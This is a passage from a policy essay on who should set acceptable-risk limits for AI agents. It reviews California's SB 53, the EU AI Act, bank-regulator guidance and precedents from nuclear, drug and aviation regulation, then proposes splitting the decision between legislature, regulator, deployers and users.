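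California's SB 53 makes these voluntary frameworks enforceable. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. Since the law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, one penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't set a common risk limit, so a developer is less likely to be penalized if its framework promises only to "consider" more safeguards than if it promises to meet a strict limit.

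SB 53 provides for some revision. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions by January 2027 and each year after. The state's emergency office will also publish annual summaries of safety incidents, which could show whether developers' limits are too loose.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to reduce the residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who makes this judgement. In practice the supplier makes it, and most of these systems don't need an outside assessment before sale. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and August 2028 for AI in products such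 as medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Those that sign the EU's code of practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk and submit them to the EU's AI Office.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance that the US regulator of national banks issued in April with two other agencies, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that regulators won't criticise a bank for not complying. Later that year, OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that does cover agents. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, now have their own list of questions. Both the framework and the list sort AI systems into risk tiers, which help examiners decide which agents need the closest scrutiny but don't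 limit how many wrong loan decisions a bank may make.

Two recent plans would give outsiders or competitors a larger role. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, perhaps measured by how well a model predicts text. These would be capability thresholds, which developers would still negotiate. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under a voluntary accord with the White House. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own controls, but someone still has to decide how much harm those controls should allow.

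### Where agencies set the level

In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, a public agency usually decides how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they comply. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that people living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents.

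The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no single limit on acceptable risk for medicines and weighs the benefits and harms of each drug. In February 2005 the makers of Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, withdrew it after a few patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The following year, patients told an FDA advisory committee that they would rather accept the risk, then estimated at about one in 1,000, than go without the drug. The FDA allowed it back on the market with strict monitoring. These patients, who would bear the risk themselves, wanted a looser limit than a regulator guided by caution alone would have set.

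A public limit gives little protection if companies control the evidence of whether they meet it. American aviation rules required catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable when Boeing developed the 737 Max. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety approval on its behalf, and Boeing underestimated the danger of a new flight-control system. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

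Many AI specialists also favour some outside control. Researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they warned that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a limit. They didn't agree on how to justify a particular threshold. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the researchers wrote the questions on the assumption that thresholds were useful, so the survey may overstate support for thresholds.

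### What each candidate knows and wants

| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests | Revenue from wider use | Shareholders and customers |
| Deployer | How often its agent makes mistakes | Lower staff costs | Owners and customers |
| User | What the task requires | Saved time | Usually an employer |
| Insurer | Claims from many companies | Premiums | Shareholders and insurance regulators |
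| Regulator | Problems across an industry, if companies report them | Less blame for disasters | Legislature and courts |
| Legislature | What voters will support | Votes | Voters |
| Citizens' panel | What people think is fair after hearing the evidence | Very little | Nobody directly |

The best-informed candidates for setting the threshold tend to gain the most from a loose one. A developer knows far more about its model than a legislator does, but it earns nothing from a delayed release. A deployer is in a similar position with its own agent.

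Regulators can be biased in the other direction, because the public is more likely to blame them for deaths that an agent causes than for deaths that an agent they blocked would have prevented. Insurers have reason to measure only the losses that their policies cover.

Citizens' panels are best suited to questions of value. In 2002 NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council advised on questions such as whether a patient's age should affect treatment decisions, but NICE made the final decisions. A similar panel could consider how much stricter a limit should be for irreversible harm, or for people who never agreed to the risk. The panel should advise rather than decide, because voters can't remove its members and whoever chooses its witnesses can influence its conclusions.

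### Dividing the decision

The legislature should decide which harms need a public limit, ban the few actions that no safeguard could make acceptable, and give a regulator the power to set the remaining limits. The regulator should set the maximum acceptable risk to third parties of death, serious injury and major irreversible loss, after hearing from a citizens' panel and from the people most exposed. It should publish its reasons and commission tests that developers don't control. Developers would have to share their own test results, and could adopt stricter limits but not looser ones.

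Deployers should set thresholds for smaller, recoverable errors, because they can count these errors and adjust the agent quickly. Users should control only the risks they bear themselves. Insurers can inspect safeguards and charge more for careless deployments, but paying a higher premium shouldn't entitle a company to exceed the public limit.

In the customer-support example, the company would choose its own limit for case closures that merchants can easily reverse. It would consult merchants on the limit, publish it and let them appeal to a person. If the agent also handled payment disputes large enough to ruin a small business, the regulator's limit on irreversible loss would apply, even if a looser one would save the company money.

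Such a system could be too slow for AI. Wales's speed limit took effect 14 months after the Senedd approved it, and the final evaluation will arrive about six years after the change. Developers can replace a model several times a year. By the time a regulator has consulted the public and heard appeals, its limit may apply to agents that nobody uses any more. The delay could also keep out new agents that are safer than the people or software they would replace.

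Setting limits on harm instead of on particular models would solve part of this problem. A maximum of one irreversible loss per 10,000 customers a year would still apply to next year's agent, although the deployer would need new evidence that the agent met it. The legislature could also let the regulator set temporary limits quickly but require it to consult before renewing them. For catastrophes that have never happened, the regulator would still have to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which new models can quickly make obsolete, and on cooperation from the developers it is supposed to control.
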